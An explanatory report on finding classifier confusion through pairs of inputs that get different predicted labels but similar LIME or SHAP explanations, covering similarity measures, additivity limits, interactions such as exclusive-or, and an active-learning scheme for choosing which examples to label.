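# Detecting model confusion from inputs with similar explanations and different predictions

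## What a prediction, an explanation and a conflicting pair are

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam. Many classifiers are too complicated to follow from input to answer, so developers run a second program, called an explanation method, to identify which parts of an input most affected the classifier's answer. Sometimes the classifier gives two inputs different labels, but the explanation method gives nearly the same reasons for both. Such a conflicting pair may mean that the model doesn't reliably separate its categories for some inputs, which this report calls model confusion. It may also mean only that the explanation left out whatever made the labels differ.

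*Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2023) proposes searching for these pairs and using them to choose new training data. It is a short workshop paper that reports one experiment, so most of the relevant evidence comes from research on related problems.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

A typical classifier computes a score for a category, often a probability, then compares it with a threshold to choose a label. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, illustrates the two steps with a weather forecast, where estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is separate from deciding whether to take an umbrella. For a model with two categories, the library's default threshold is a probability of 0.5, or a score of 0.0 if the model's scores are not probabilities. These defaults may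 not suit the task, according to scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*.

The threshold affects which pairs count as conflicting because it can give opposite labels to inputs with nearly equal scores. Two reviews with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels, while reviews with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label.

The predicted label is the category the model assigns to an input. The true label is the category the input actually belongs to, which in practice is usually the one a human annotator chose. The definition of a conflicting pair doesn't use true labels, so developers can look for these pairs in data that nobody has annotated.

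### How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, and a local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input. The most common local explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature of the input (each word, say) a signed number for its effect on the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that an attribution always concerns the score of a particular class and measures effects against a reference point.

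LIME is one of the two methods that come up most often. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier without access to its internals. To explain a prediction about a sentence, LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words deleted and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the scores from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and using at most a set number of words, K. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. A word whose removal sharply lowers the score gets a large positive coefficient.

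The limit K keeps the explanation readable, but it means that LIME omits some words by design. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to the sampling noise from its random deletions, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes documented instability when users run LIME repeatedly on the same input.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a base value, the average score expected when no feature of the input is known. They then reveal the features one at a time and record how much each one changes the expected score. The order can affect the result, because a word may matter more once another word is known, so a feature's SHAP value is its average effect over all possible orders. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of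 features grows, so software approximates the values.

This construction gives SHAP its additive property:

score = base value + sum of all the attributions

Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy, and Sarpong and Commey call it completeness. LIME's formula is also a sum, but Lundberg and Lee point out that its default settings are rules of thumb and do not guarantee that the sum equals the model's score.

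### A constructed conflicting pair

An invented, deliberately crude review classifier starts every review with a score of 1.0. The word "bad" subtracts 1.5 and "not" adds 0.8. No other word has any effect, and a score above zero means positive. "The food was bad" scores −0.5 and is classified as negative, while "The food was not bad" scores 0.3 and is classified as positive.

Suppose also that a fifth of all reviews contain "bad", that half contain "not", and that the two words occur independently. The average score, and so the base value, is then 1.1. The SHAP attributions for the positive score work out like this:

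| Input | Base value | "bad" | "not" | Score | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food was bad | 1.1 | −1.2 | −0.4 (absent) | −0.5 | negative |
| The food was not bad | 1.1 | −1.2 | +0.4 (present) | +0.3 | positive |

If the explanation shows only the most important word, as many displays do for brevity, it highlights "bad" in both sentences, with a value of −1.2 each time. The sentences are then a conflicting pair, because their labels differ but their displayed explanations match. Their full attributions differ by 0.8 on the word "not", which the short display omits. This difference equals the gap between the two scores.

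Both predicted labels are correct, so the pair is partly a false alarm, but anyone who followed it up would notice that the model treats "not" as mildly positive wherever it occurs. The model gives "The food was not good" a score of 1.8 and wrongly labels it positive. Real pairs will seldom reveal an error this easily, but the example shows why a conflicting pair is a reason to look further and not a finding in itself.

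The table uses common-class explanations, which explain the score of the same class, here positive, for both inputs. Many tools by default use own-class explanations, which explain whichever class the model predicted. The model predicts negative for the first sentence, and evidence for negative is evidence against positive. An own-class explanation would therefore give "bad" a value of +1.2 in the first sentence and −1.2 in the second. A display that highlights words without their signs would look the same under either convention.

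Models that can represent negation behave differently from the crude model. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran LIME on the sentence "This is not bad." with a neural network that reads word sequences. LIME gave both "not" and "bad" positive weight, because only their combination was responsible for the positive prediction.

SHAP's averaging can produce the same pattern. A model might give a probability of "positive" of 0.5 when neither word is known, 0.2 with "bad" alone, 0.4 with "not" alone and 0.9 with both. If "bad" is added first, it changes the score by −0.3 and "not" then changes it by +0.7. If "not" is added first, the changes are −0.1 for "not" and +0.5 for "bad". The averages are +0.1 for "bad" and +0.3 for "not", which together raise the score from 0.5 to 0.9. In "The food was bad", the same model would give "bad" −0.3.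 The explanations of the two sentences would then match only if the display ignored signs and favoured "bad" over "not", which has the larger weight. Whether a pair counts as conflicting therefore depends on the format of the explanation as well as on the model.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) calls an explanation method consistent if inputs with the same explanation always get the same prediction. A conflicting pair with identical explanations therefore violates consistency. The paper measures a method's consistency as the probability that an input has the same predicted label as another input drawn at random from those with the identical explanation. On movie reviews, a method that highlighted the single word with the largest coefficient in a linear model had an estimated consistency of about 0.69. This estimate tends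 to be low because an explanation that appears only once in the sample adds nothing to the score, but one-word highlights clearly still allow many conflicts.

No explanation method could eliminate all of that room. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, use the pair "great" and "not great". The second text contains all of the first but has the opposite label, so no highlighted stretch of the first can guarantee its label for every text that contains that stretch. In SST-2, a standard collection of movie-review sentences and phrases, 21% of the items are contained in a longer item with a different label. This figure describes the dataset's labels, not any model's predictions, and it is high partly because the collection includes fragments cut from longer sentences. Still, it shows that the "not bad" problem also occurs outside invented examples,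 at least for explanations that consist of a highlighted stretch of text.

### Three patterns that are easy to mix up

The most familiar pattern is a pair of similar inputs with different labels, such as "The food was bad" and "The food was not bad", which share four words. A developer can find such pairs without an explanation method by searching for the closest example with a different label, which researchers call the nearest unlike neighbour. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note that a similar example meant to reassure a user about a prediction is confusing if the model predicts something different for it. They also caution that people and models may rely on different similarities. For example, a person may consider two red, round objects similar because of their colour, while the model uses their shape.

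Two inputs with similar explanations but different labels form a conflicting pair, even if the inputs themselves don't look alike. For example, a long complaint about a bad hotel and a brief note that a film was not bad share almost nothing except the word "bad", which both explanations highlight, so a search on the raw text would probably not pair them. Nguyen and Ghose describe pairs that are either similar or have similar explanations, and their scoring formula combines both kinds of similarity.

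Two inputs that get the same label for different reasons are not a conflicting pair, and the difference in reasons is often harmless. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) uses a toy rule that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". One review can satisfy the rule with "good" and another with "not bad". When a single review contains all three words, an explanation method called Anchors, which looks for a short set of words sufficient for the prediction, returns only "good", while LIME also gives some weight to "not" and "bad". A short explanation can therefore correctly identify what was enough for the label and still omit words that the model's rule uses.

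Nguyen and Ghose's paper opens with two restaurant reviews that a quick reader could mistake for a conflicting pair. One is sincere ("I love the food here!"). In the other, the writer sarcastically reports a one-star rating as the measure of how much they like the food. The classifier predicts positive for both, so the pair does not conflict. The explanation of the sarcastic review should still catch a developer's attention, because the words that most influenced the classifier led it to the wrong answer.

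The two reviews do have different true labels, however. Nguyen and Ghose suggest extending their method to look for inputs with different true labels and similar explanations for those labels. That search might find the sarcastic review, but only after someone had labelled it. The ordinary search, which uses predicted labels, would miss it unless the model predicted negative for another review with a similar explanation.

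### One model, one explanation method

A conflicting pair consists of two inputs to one model, but explanations were used earlier to compare two models on the same input. *Why Should I Trust You?* showed explanations from competing classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One classifier was right on 94% of held-out test posts, yet its explanation highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The comparison helped people decide which model to trust, but it did not show that either model had trouble telling two particular posts apart.

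Both explanations in a pair must also come from the same method. Sarpong and Commey report that, across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a value of 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order of importance). If one input were explained with LIME and the other with SHAP, whether the explanations matched would be weak evidence about the model.

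### From a flagged pair to a repair

Nguyen and Ghose place their proposal within active learning, a family of methods for choosing which unlabelled examples people should label next to improve the model most. Developers train a model on a small labelled set, pick examples from a large unlabelled pool, have people label them, and retrain the model, usually over several rounds.

In their workflow, a surprising explanation leads directly to a search for similar examples, and then to labelling and retraining. Since a conflict can also come from a truncated or unstable explanation, it makes sense to put some checking in between. The full sequence then has six steps:

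1. Explain. The developer takes a sample of inputs and runs one explanation method on all of them. Nguyen and Ghose put the number of explanations that a practitioner might study by hand in the hundreds.
2. Compare. A similarity measure shows which explanations resemble each other.
3. Flag. The developer picks out pairs with similar explanations and different predicted labels.
4. Check. A longer explanation, or a repeated run, shows whether the resemblance holds up or whether a missing "not" accounts for it.
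5. Investigate. Somebody reads the inputs, finds out their true labels and looks for other cases of the same kind.
6. Repair. Depending on the cause, the developer collects more labelled examples, corrects existing labels or changes the model, and then tests whether the change helped on data that played no part in choosing it.

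## Measuring explanation similarity and what a conflict implies

Before searching for conflicting pairs, developers must decide when two explanations count as similar. Common measures can rank the same pairs differently, and the choice of measure also affects what a conflict implies. If two attributions are very close in L1 distance but the predicted labels differ, both scores must be near the threshold. By other measures, the attributions can match perfectly even when the model classifies two differently labeled inputs confidently and correctly.

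### Similarity measures and what they ignore

Comparing two attributions means comparing two lists of numbers, a and b, whose entries refer to the same features in the same order. The dot product multiplies the two numbers for each feature and adds up the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

A feature raises the dot product of two explanations if its attributions have the same sign in both, and lowers it if the signs differ. Nguyen and Ghose use this measure, treating explanations as similar if the result is positive and different if it is zero or negative. However, the dot product has no upper limit, and it depends on the size of the attributions as well as their agreement. The explanation (3, −1) has a dot product of 10 with itself and 20 with (6, −2), so by this measure it is more similar to the larger explanation than to itself.

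Cosine similarity divides the dot product of the two lists by the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This removes the effect of size, so tripling every number in an explanation leaves its cosine similarities unchanged. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs.

L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the lists' entries, |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …, and Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Both reflect the size and sign of the entries, and both are zero only if the lists are identical. Euclidean distance gives more weight to one big difference than to many small ones, while L1 distance treats one difference of 0.5 the same as five differences of 0.1. Whether a distance is large depends on the scale of the model's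 scores. A distance of 0.2 is trivial if scores run from −10 to 10, but not if they are probabilities.

For example, suppose a model uses a restaurant's food rating and waiting time to predict whether a customer will come back, and the base value and threshold are both 0. One customer's attributions are (3, −1), which add up to a score of 2, and another's are (2, −2.5), which add up to −0.5. Their labels differ, and their attributions have a dot product of 8.5 and a cosine of 0.84. Two other customers have weaker attributions, (0.3, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.3). Their scores are 0.1 and −0.1, so their labels differ too, but their dot product is only 0.12 and their cosine is 0.92. The first pair is therefore more similar by dot product, by a factor of about 70, but the second pair is more similar by cosine.

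Other measures discard the numbers and keep only the order of the features. Spearman's rank correlation compares each feature's rank in the two explanations. If R and R′ are the two ranks of a feature, d is the number of features and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(R − R′)² / (d(d² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation instead compares the order of every pair of features. If C pairs come in the same order in both explanations and D pairs come in the opposite order, the correlation is (C − D)/(C + D). *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute attribution and uses both measures to check whether explanations of tabular data stay similar after small changes to the input. This ranking discards the direction and size of each feature's effect.

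In the restaurant example, ranking the features by absolute value puts the food rating first for one customer in each pair and the waiting time first for the other, so the rank correlation is −1 for both pairs. Ranking by signed value puts the food rating first for all four customers, so the correlation is +1. With only two features, the correlation can't fall between these extremes. The choice of ranking also affects longer feature lists, though less severely, so describing the measure as "Spearman correlation" is incomplete without specifying whether the developer ranked absolute or signed values.

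Top-k overlap, a simpler measure, takes the k features with the largest absolute attributions in each explanation and computes the fraction that appear in both. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) calls this feature agreement and defines three stricter versions. Sign agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same sign in both explanations, rank agreement requires it to have the same rank, and signed rank agreement requires both. All four use the size of the attributions only to rank features, and they ignore everything outside the top k.

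| Measure | (3, −1) and (2, −2.5) | (0.3, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 8.5 | 0.12 |
| Cosine | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| L1 distance | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| Spearman, absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| Spearman, signed values | 1 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 1 |

For images, an explanation is usually a heatmap, and researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM):

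SSIM(A, B) = (2μ_A μ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂))

Here μ is the mean of a map, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominator away from zero. The covariance compares each pixel with the pixel in the same position on the other map. This suits *Uncertainty Gating*, which compares the explanation of an image with that of a slightly altered copy, but the two images in a conflicting pair are usually different photographs. If the model recognises a dog by its ears in both, but the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other, SSIM will be low and the search will probably miss the pair.

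*The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) compares explanations across different images, within a class and between classes. Besides SSIM, Spearman and a top-k measure, it uses Pearson correlation, which is cosine similarity after subtracting each explanation's average attribution. That subtraction matters if the aim is to explain a label, because it can remove the difference between a positive and a negative score. For example, the attributions (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (−0.3, −0.2, −0.1) have a Pearson correlation of 1, but with a base value of 0 they sum to scores of 0.6 and −0.6.

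### Choosing a measure

There is no agreed best measure of explanation similarity. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Rahnama (2023) writes that evaluations of explanations are highly sensitive to the choice of measure. He suggests cosine similarity for text and images, and rank correlation for tabular data because tools usually present its features sorted by importance. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) also favours Spearman's rank correlation, because differences in scale don't affect it. The paper includes cosine similarity among the measures that scale might distort, which seems wrong, at least when all the attributions are multiplied by the same positive number.

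People who work with explanations pay most attention to the top-ranked features. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of these, 21 mentioned differences in the set of top features (they usually looked at the top 5 to 10), 19 mentioned the direction of the effects, and 18 mentioned the order of the features. All but one thought that the numerical values in the explanations weren't directly comparable.

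Attribution sizes are hard to compare across explanation methods, such as between a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value. The two explanations in a conflicting pair come from the same model and method, so this problem mostly disappears. Ignoring the sizes would discard some of what determined the labels.

Dasgupta and colleagues simplified SHAP explanations in several ways and measured the consistency of each version. Their results give some evidence that the choice of simplification matters. On Covtype, a dataset with seven types of forest cover, they kept only the identity and signs of the five largest attributions. Few of the resulting explanations were unique, but consistency was just 0.41, so a large share of the matches were conflicts. Rounding every attribution down to one decimal place gave a consistency of 0.68 on the same data, even though it left more explanations unique, which lowers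 the estimate. On a chess dataset, however, rounding left every explanation unique, so there were no matches to assess.

Normalising explanations before comparing them can also remove information. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the absolute value of each attribution by the sum of the absolute values, so (3, −1) and (−3, 1) both become (0.75, 0.25), even though with a base value of 0 the model's scores are 2 and −2. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of desirable properties of explanations, describes image comparisons that first rescale the weights to add up to one. This works for heatmaps without negative values, but signed attributions can add up to a negative number, and dividing by it reverses every sign, so (2, −2.5) becomes (−4, 5).

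Developers also need a cutoff for how close two explanations must be to count as similar. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) addresses a related problem, where two models give contradictory predictions but similar explanations for the same input. It sets the cutoff relative to the distances between explanations when the predictions agree. The same approach could work for conflicting pairs. A developer could measure the typical distance between explanations of inputs with the same label, then flag pairs with different labels whose explanations are at least that close.

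### The limit that additivity sets

L1 distance has a practical advantage for SHAP and other methods whose attributions and base value sum to the score, because it limits how far apart the two scores can be. The short argument below derives this limit from the additive property and is original, not a published result.

Let a and b be common-class attributions for inputs x and y, so that both explain the same class's score. The base value is the same for both inputs and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

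score(x) − score(y) = (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + …

A sum can't be larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of its terms. Therefore

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

and the right-hand side is the L1 distance. If the labels differ, one score is on each side of the threshold, so the two distances to the threshold add up to the gap between the scores. Neither score can then be further from the threshold than the L1 distance, and at least one must be within half of it.

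The weakly scored restaurant customers have an L1 distance of 0.2 and scores of 0.1 and −0.1, while the strongly scored ones have an L1 distance of 2.5 and scores of 2 and −0.5. The gap between the scores equals the L1 distance in both cases because both features contribute to the gap in the same direction. Usually some differences cancel, and the gap is smaller than the distance. At an L1 distance of zero the scores must be equal, which is why Dasgupta and colleagues could prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent.

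Euclidean distance puts a weaker limit on the gap between scores, because the gap can be as large as the distance times the square root of the number of features. If 400 features each differ by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is only 0.2, but the scores could differ by 4. Two explanations can therefore look nearly the same on every feature even when their scores are far apart.

The limit also makes strict matching less useful. If the L1 cutoff is tight, a search for conflicting pairs finds only inputs near the decision threshold, which a developer could find without explanations by sorting the scores. The explanations help group those inputs. For example, sorting might put 200 reviews near the threshold, and comparing attributions would show which of them depend on the same words.

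Several common practices break the assumptions behind the limit. Approximate SHAP values may not add up exactly, so the errors for both inputs then have to be added to the L1 distance. A text tool may calculate the base value from a fully masked sentence, so the base can vary between sentences, and that difference has to be added too. LIME's formula is not guaranteed to match the model's score, and its constant term can differ between inputs.

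Leaving out absent features has a similar effect. Nguyen and Ghose multiply each weight by the feature's value before comparing explanations, which removes absent words if the features record whether a word is present. For the two sentences from the invented review classifier, the full L1 distance is 0.8, all of it from "not". Setting the weight of "not" to zero in the sentence that lacks it reduces the distance to 0.4, less than the 0.8 gap between the scores.

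With more than two classes, explanations of a single class are not enough. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for classes A, B and C, and another has 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The model predicts A for the first and B for the second, but the attributions for class A could be identical. To get a comparable limit, a developer has to explain the difference between the scores for A and B on both inputs. The threshold for choosing between those two classes is a difference of zero.

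A score's distance from the threshold doesn't show how close the input is to a point where the label changes. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that outputs 2x₂² if x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. When x₂ is 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x₁ crosses zero. If the threshold is zero, inputs just either side of the jump are almost identical, but their scores are far from the threshold. The SHAP attribution for x₁ is the same size whether x₁ is barely above zero or far above it, so it doesn't show how close the jump is either. The paper proposes a version of SHAP that captures this by comparing each input mainly with nearby ones.

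### How cosine similarity removes the limit

Suppose a classifier has a base value of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. One input has attributions of (0.06, 0.04) and a score of 0.4, while another has attributions of (0.18, 0.12) and a score of 0.6. The second list is three times the first, so their cosine similarity is 1, but the predicted labels differ. This conflict arises because the two features contribute to the score in the same proportions for both inputs, but only the second input's contributions are large enough to bring the score above the threshold.

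Two inputs can have common-class attributions with a cosine of 1 and still get different labels when the base value isn't at the threshold. A cosine of 1 means the attributions are proportional, so both scores must be on the same side of the base value. The labels differ only if the threshold lies between the two scores. This can easily happen when one class is much rarer than the other, since the average predicted probability may then be far from 0.5. If the base value and the threshold were equal, a cosine of exactly 1 would guarantee the same label.

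A cosine slightly below 1 gives no such guarantee, even when the base value is at the threshold. Multiplying the explanations (0.3, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.3) by 100 leaves their cosine at 0.92 but moves their scores from 0.1 and −0.1 to 10 and −10. A high cosine therefore can't show that the model was undecided. A developer who prefers cosine because it finds inputs with the same mix of reasons should also check the scores.

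### Own-class explanations point the other way

All the examples so far use common-class explanations. A match means something different with own-class explanations. If a two-class model gives the inputs different labels, switching from common-class to own-class explanations reverses the signs in only one of the two lists, so the dot product and the cosine also change sign. The restaurant customers' cosine of 0.84 would become −0.84.

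Similar own-class explanations in a two-class model therefore mean that the same features push the two inputs' positive-class scores in opposite directions, and the L1 limit no longer applies. If the own-class attributions are identical, the two scores are equally far from the base value, on opposite sides of it. With a base value of 0.5, they could be 0 and 1.

Nguyen and Ghose define an explanation as an account of the model's prediction for an input. This sounds like the own-class convention, but their formula works with either convention. For a two-class model, the two conventions would select entirely different pairs, because a dot product that is positive under one is negative under the other. With more classes, this reversal is not exact, because evidence against one class may favour any of the others.

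Many own-class matches will be harmless. Suppose a bank's model gives one applicant a 0.9 probability of approval because of a high income and another a 0.1 probability because of a low income, so it approves the first and rejects the second. With a base value of 0.5, both own-class explanations assign +0.4 to income and zero to everything else. The explanations are identical and the predicted labels differ, but the model isn't confused, because it uses income to decide both cases.

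The match is more informative if the feature has the same value in both inputs. In an additive model, each feature contributes to the score separately, so its SHAP value depends only on its own value. This holds if the features are independent or if the software ignores the known features when it fills in unknown ones. If the same word counts for "positive" in one review and against it in another, its effect must depend on the rest of the text, a dependence called an interaction.

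### Exclusive-or: a conflict without an error

The simplest interaction is exclusive-or, which gives label 1 if two binary inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, use it as an example of two features that together determine the label, although neither feature alone is related to the label. The following calculation, also original to this report, assumes that the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the model follows the rule perfectly.

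The base value is 0.5, because half of all inputs have label 1. The input (0, 1) has a score of 1. When SHAP reveals the first value, the expected score stays at 0.5, because the second value is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Revealing the second value then raises the score to 1, so the second feature gets the whole increase of 0.5. In the other order, the first feature gets it. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.25. For (0, 0), the score falls to 0 instead, so each feature gets −0.25.

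| Input | Predicted label | Attributions for label 1 | Own-class attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

All four own-class explanations are identical, so all four pairs with different labels are conflicts. The model makes no errors and is fully confident in every prediction. More training examples wouldn't improve it. Common-class explanations produce no conflicts here, because their cosine is −1 and their L1 distance is 1 whenever the labels differ.

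The conflicts occur because SHAP has to express a joint effect as separate contributions. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a paper on additive models, describes the general rule that the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, divides a pure interaction equally among the features involved. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values are of limited use for non-additive models even when the features are independent. In one of its examples, a model multiplies independent features that each have an average of zero, and each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value.

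The example also puts in doubt a principle behind some tests of explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) and *How Good is your Explanation?* both hold that one explanation can't account for two different outcomes. This is true of complete common-class attributions from an additive method, but not of the own-class attributions in the table, which are correct by SHAP's definition for every input.

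LIME can produce a similar conflict. Dasgupta and colleagues tested it on a version of exclusive-or in which the label is 1 if two numbers have the same sign. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) differ only in the first number and have different labels. LIME gave both the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 on the second number and none on the first.

The choice of baseline can also affect whether inputs conflict. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features to show that the way an attribution method splits an interaction can change with the baseline. The same is true of exclusive-or. If SHAP compares every input with the fixed point (0, 0) instead of an average over all four inputs, the own-class attributions become (0, 1) for the input (0, 1), (1, 0) for the input (1, 0), and (0, 0) for the other two. Only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have matching explanations,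 and they have the same label, so every conflict disappears even though the model is the same.

### Possible causes of a conflict

Nguyen and Ghose suspect that a conflict may mean the model needs more examples of the same kind before it can tell the inputs apart confidently. This explanation fits best when both inputs are near a boundary between classes, which similar attributions for the same class would indicate. Even then, the boundary may be in the right place. Reviews range from glowing to scathing, so any classifier that sorts them into two groups will put some very similar reviews in different groups.

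An interaction is a more likely cause if the own-class explanations match and the model is confident about both inputs. The model may have correctly learned an interaction, such as exclusive-or, or it may have learned one that holds only in its training data. The attributions look the same in either case, so telling them apart requires checking the true labels.

The model may also lack the information it needs to separate the inputs. Missing information produces conflicts when it leaves the model with weak evidence, so that scores fall near the threshold and incidental features decide the labels. If two inputs are identical in every feature the model receives, an ordinary classifier gives them the same score and label, so there is no conflict. For example, a classifier that only counts words can't distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good". A search based on predicted labels would miss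 that pair, but the search based on true labels that Nguyen and Ghose suggest could find it.

Wrong training labels can have much the same effect. If annotators marked some complaints as urgent and nearly identical ones as routine, a flexible model may reproduce the split by giving weight to incidental words. The explanations would match on the main words and differ slightly on the rest, as they would near an ordinary decision boundary. Someone has to look at the training data to distinguish labeling errors from an ordinary boundary.

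Finally, the explanation may be incomplete or wrong. Rahnama's "blame problem" is the difficulty of telling whether the explanation method or the model caused a poor result in a test of explanations. In one of his examples, small changes to an input near a boundary alter the prediction sharply, and the explanation changes with it. An evaluator might attribute the instability to the explanation method when it comes from the model. The same uncertainty applies to conflicting pairs. Nguyen and Ghose's experiment doesn't resolve it, because it measured the retrained model's accuracy and did not sort the pairs by cause.

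For additive methods, a simple comparison can reveal some incomplete explanations. If two inputs' scores differ by more than the L1 distance between their displayed attributions for the same class, the display must have left something out. The one-word display of "The food was bad" and "The food was not bad" fails this check because the L1 distance is zero but the scores differ.

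## Scoring pairs and retrieving more examples to label

Nguyen and Ghose score each explained input by how strongly it conflicts with the others, without trying to work out what caused each conflict. They then use these scores to choose which inputs from a large unlabelled pool people should label next.

The method uses a formula so that a computer can do the developer's job. Testing a workflow in which people read explanations normally takes a user study, which is slow and expensive. A formula can run on any labeled dataset and can be compared directly with other ways of choosing examples.

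### One round of the algorithm

The pool may contain millions of unlabelled inputs from the classifier's users. The explanation budget is the number of explanations a developer can study. The labelling budget is the number of inputs annotators can label in one round, which Nguyen and Ghose put at hundreds to thousands.

1. Sample. The developer draws inputs at random from the pool, up to the explanation budget.
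2. Explain. The explanation method gives each sampled input i a list of weights, qᵢ, with one weight per feature. The input itself also becomes a list of numbers, xᵢ, over the same features. For text, an entry can be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent. Multiplying qᵢ and xᵢ entry by entry gives the input's contribution vector, vᵢ.
3. Compare. The similarity of two explanations is the dot product of their contribution vectors, Aᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ. These similarities fill a square table, A.
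4. Mark the different labels. A second table, B, has Bᵢⱼ = 1 if the model predicts different labels for inputs i and j, and 0 if it predicts the same label.
5. Score. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry removes every pair with the same label. Adding up what remains in row i gives the input's conflict score, Cᵢ.
6. Rank the pool. Each pool input p gets a retrieval score, W(p) = C₁(xₚ · x₁) + C₂(xₚ · x₂) + …, so it scores highly if it resembles sampled inputs with high conflict scores.
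7. Label and retrain. Annotators label the highest-ranked inputs, up to the labelling budget, and the developer trains the model again on the old and new examples together.

The next round starts from the retrained model, whose predictions and explanations may both be different.

Step 6 uses only the pool inputs' features, so the developer doesn't need to run the classifier on the pool or explain its predictions there. That could save a lot of computing when the pool is large. If each explanation takes 100 predictions, explaining 200 inputs takes 20,000 predictions, while searching a pool of a million inputs for uncertain predictions takes a million. With a pool of 2,900, the search would take only 2,900 predictions, fewer than the 20,000 for the explanations.

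The multiplication in step 2 suits LIME better than SHAP. Multiplying a LIME coefficient by the feature's value gives the feature's contribution to LIME's formula, but a SHAP value is already a contribution. Multiplying a SHAP value by 1 or 0 only removes absent words, but multiplying it by a numerical feature counts the feature's value twice and makes the result depend on units. If a table records age in months instead of years, the product for age becomes 12 times larger and its part of every dot product 144 times larger, although the model and its explanations are the same. Nguyen and Ghose present the formula as suitable for tabular data too, but with SHAP it is probably better to skip the multiplication there.

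### A worked example with three inputs

The paper illustrates the scoring with three sampled inputs, whose explanations have these similarities:

| A | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Input 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Input 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

The model predicts one label for input 1 and another for inputs 2 and 3. B is therefore 1 for the pairs that include input 1 and another input, and 0 everywhere else. The similarity of 0.3 between inputs 2 and 3 drops out because they share a label, and so do the 1s on the diagonal, because an input can't conflict with itself. The rows then add up to

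C₁ = 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5
C₂ = 0.7
C₃ = 0.8

or C = (1.5, 0.7, 0.8). Input 1 gets the highest conflict score because it takes part in both conflicts.

For the retrieval step, the paper gives each input two features and multiplies them by its conflict score. It stops there, but the calculation is easy to finish. Adding up the weighted vectors gives (1.208, 3.505), and the dot product of this sum with any pool input is that input's retrieval score. The sampled inputs are part of the pool, so they have retrieval scores too:

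| Input | Features x | C | C times x | Retrieval score W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.5 | (1.05, 0.3) | 1.55 |
| 2 | (0.34, 1.15) | 0.7 | (0.238, 0.805) | 4.44 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 3) | 0.8 | (−0.08, 2.4) | 10.39 |
| Sum | | | (1.208, 3.505) | |

Input 1 has the most conflicts and ranks last. Input 3 ranks first by a wide margin, mainly because its second feature is so large.

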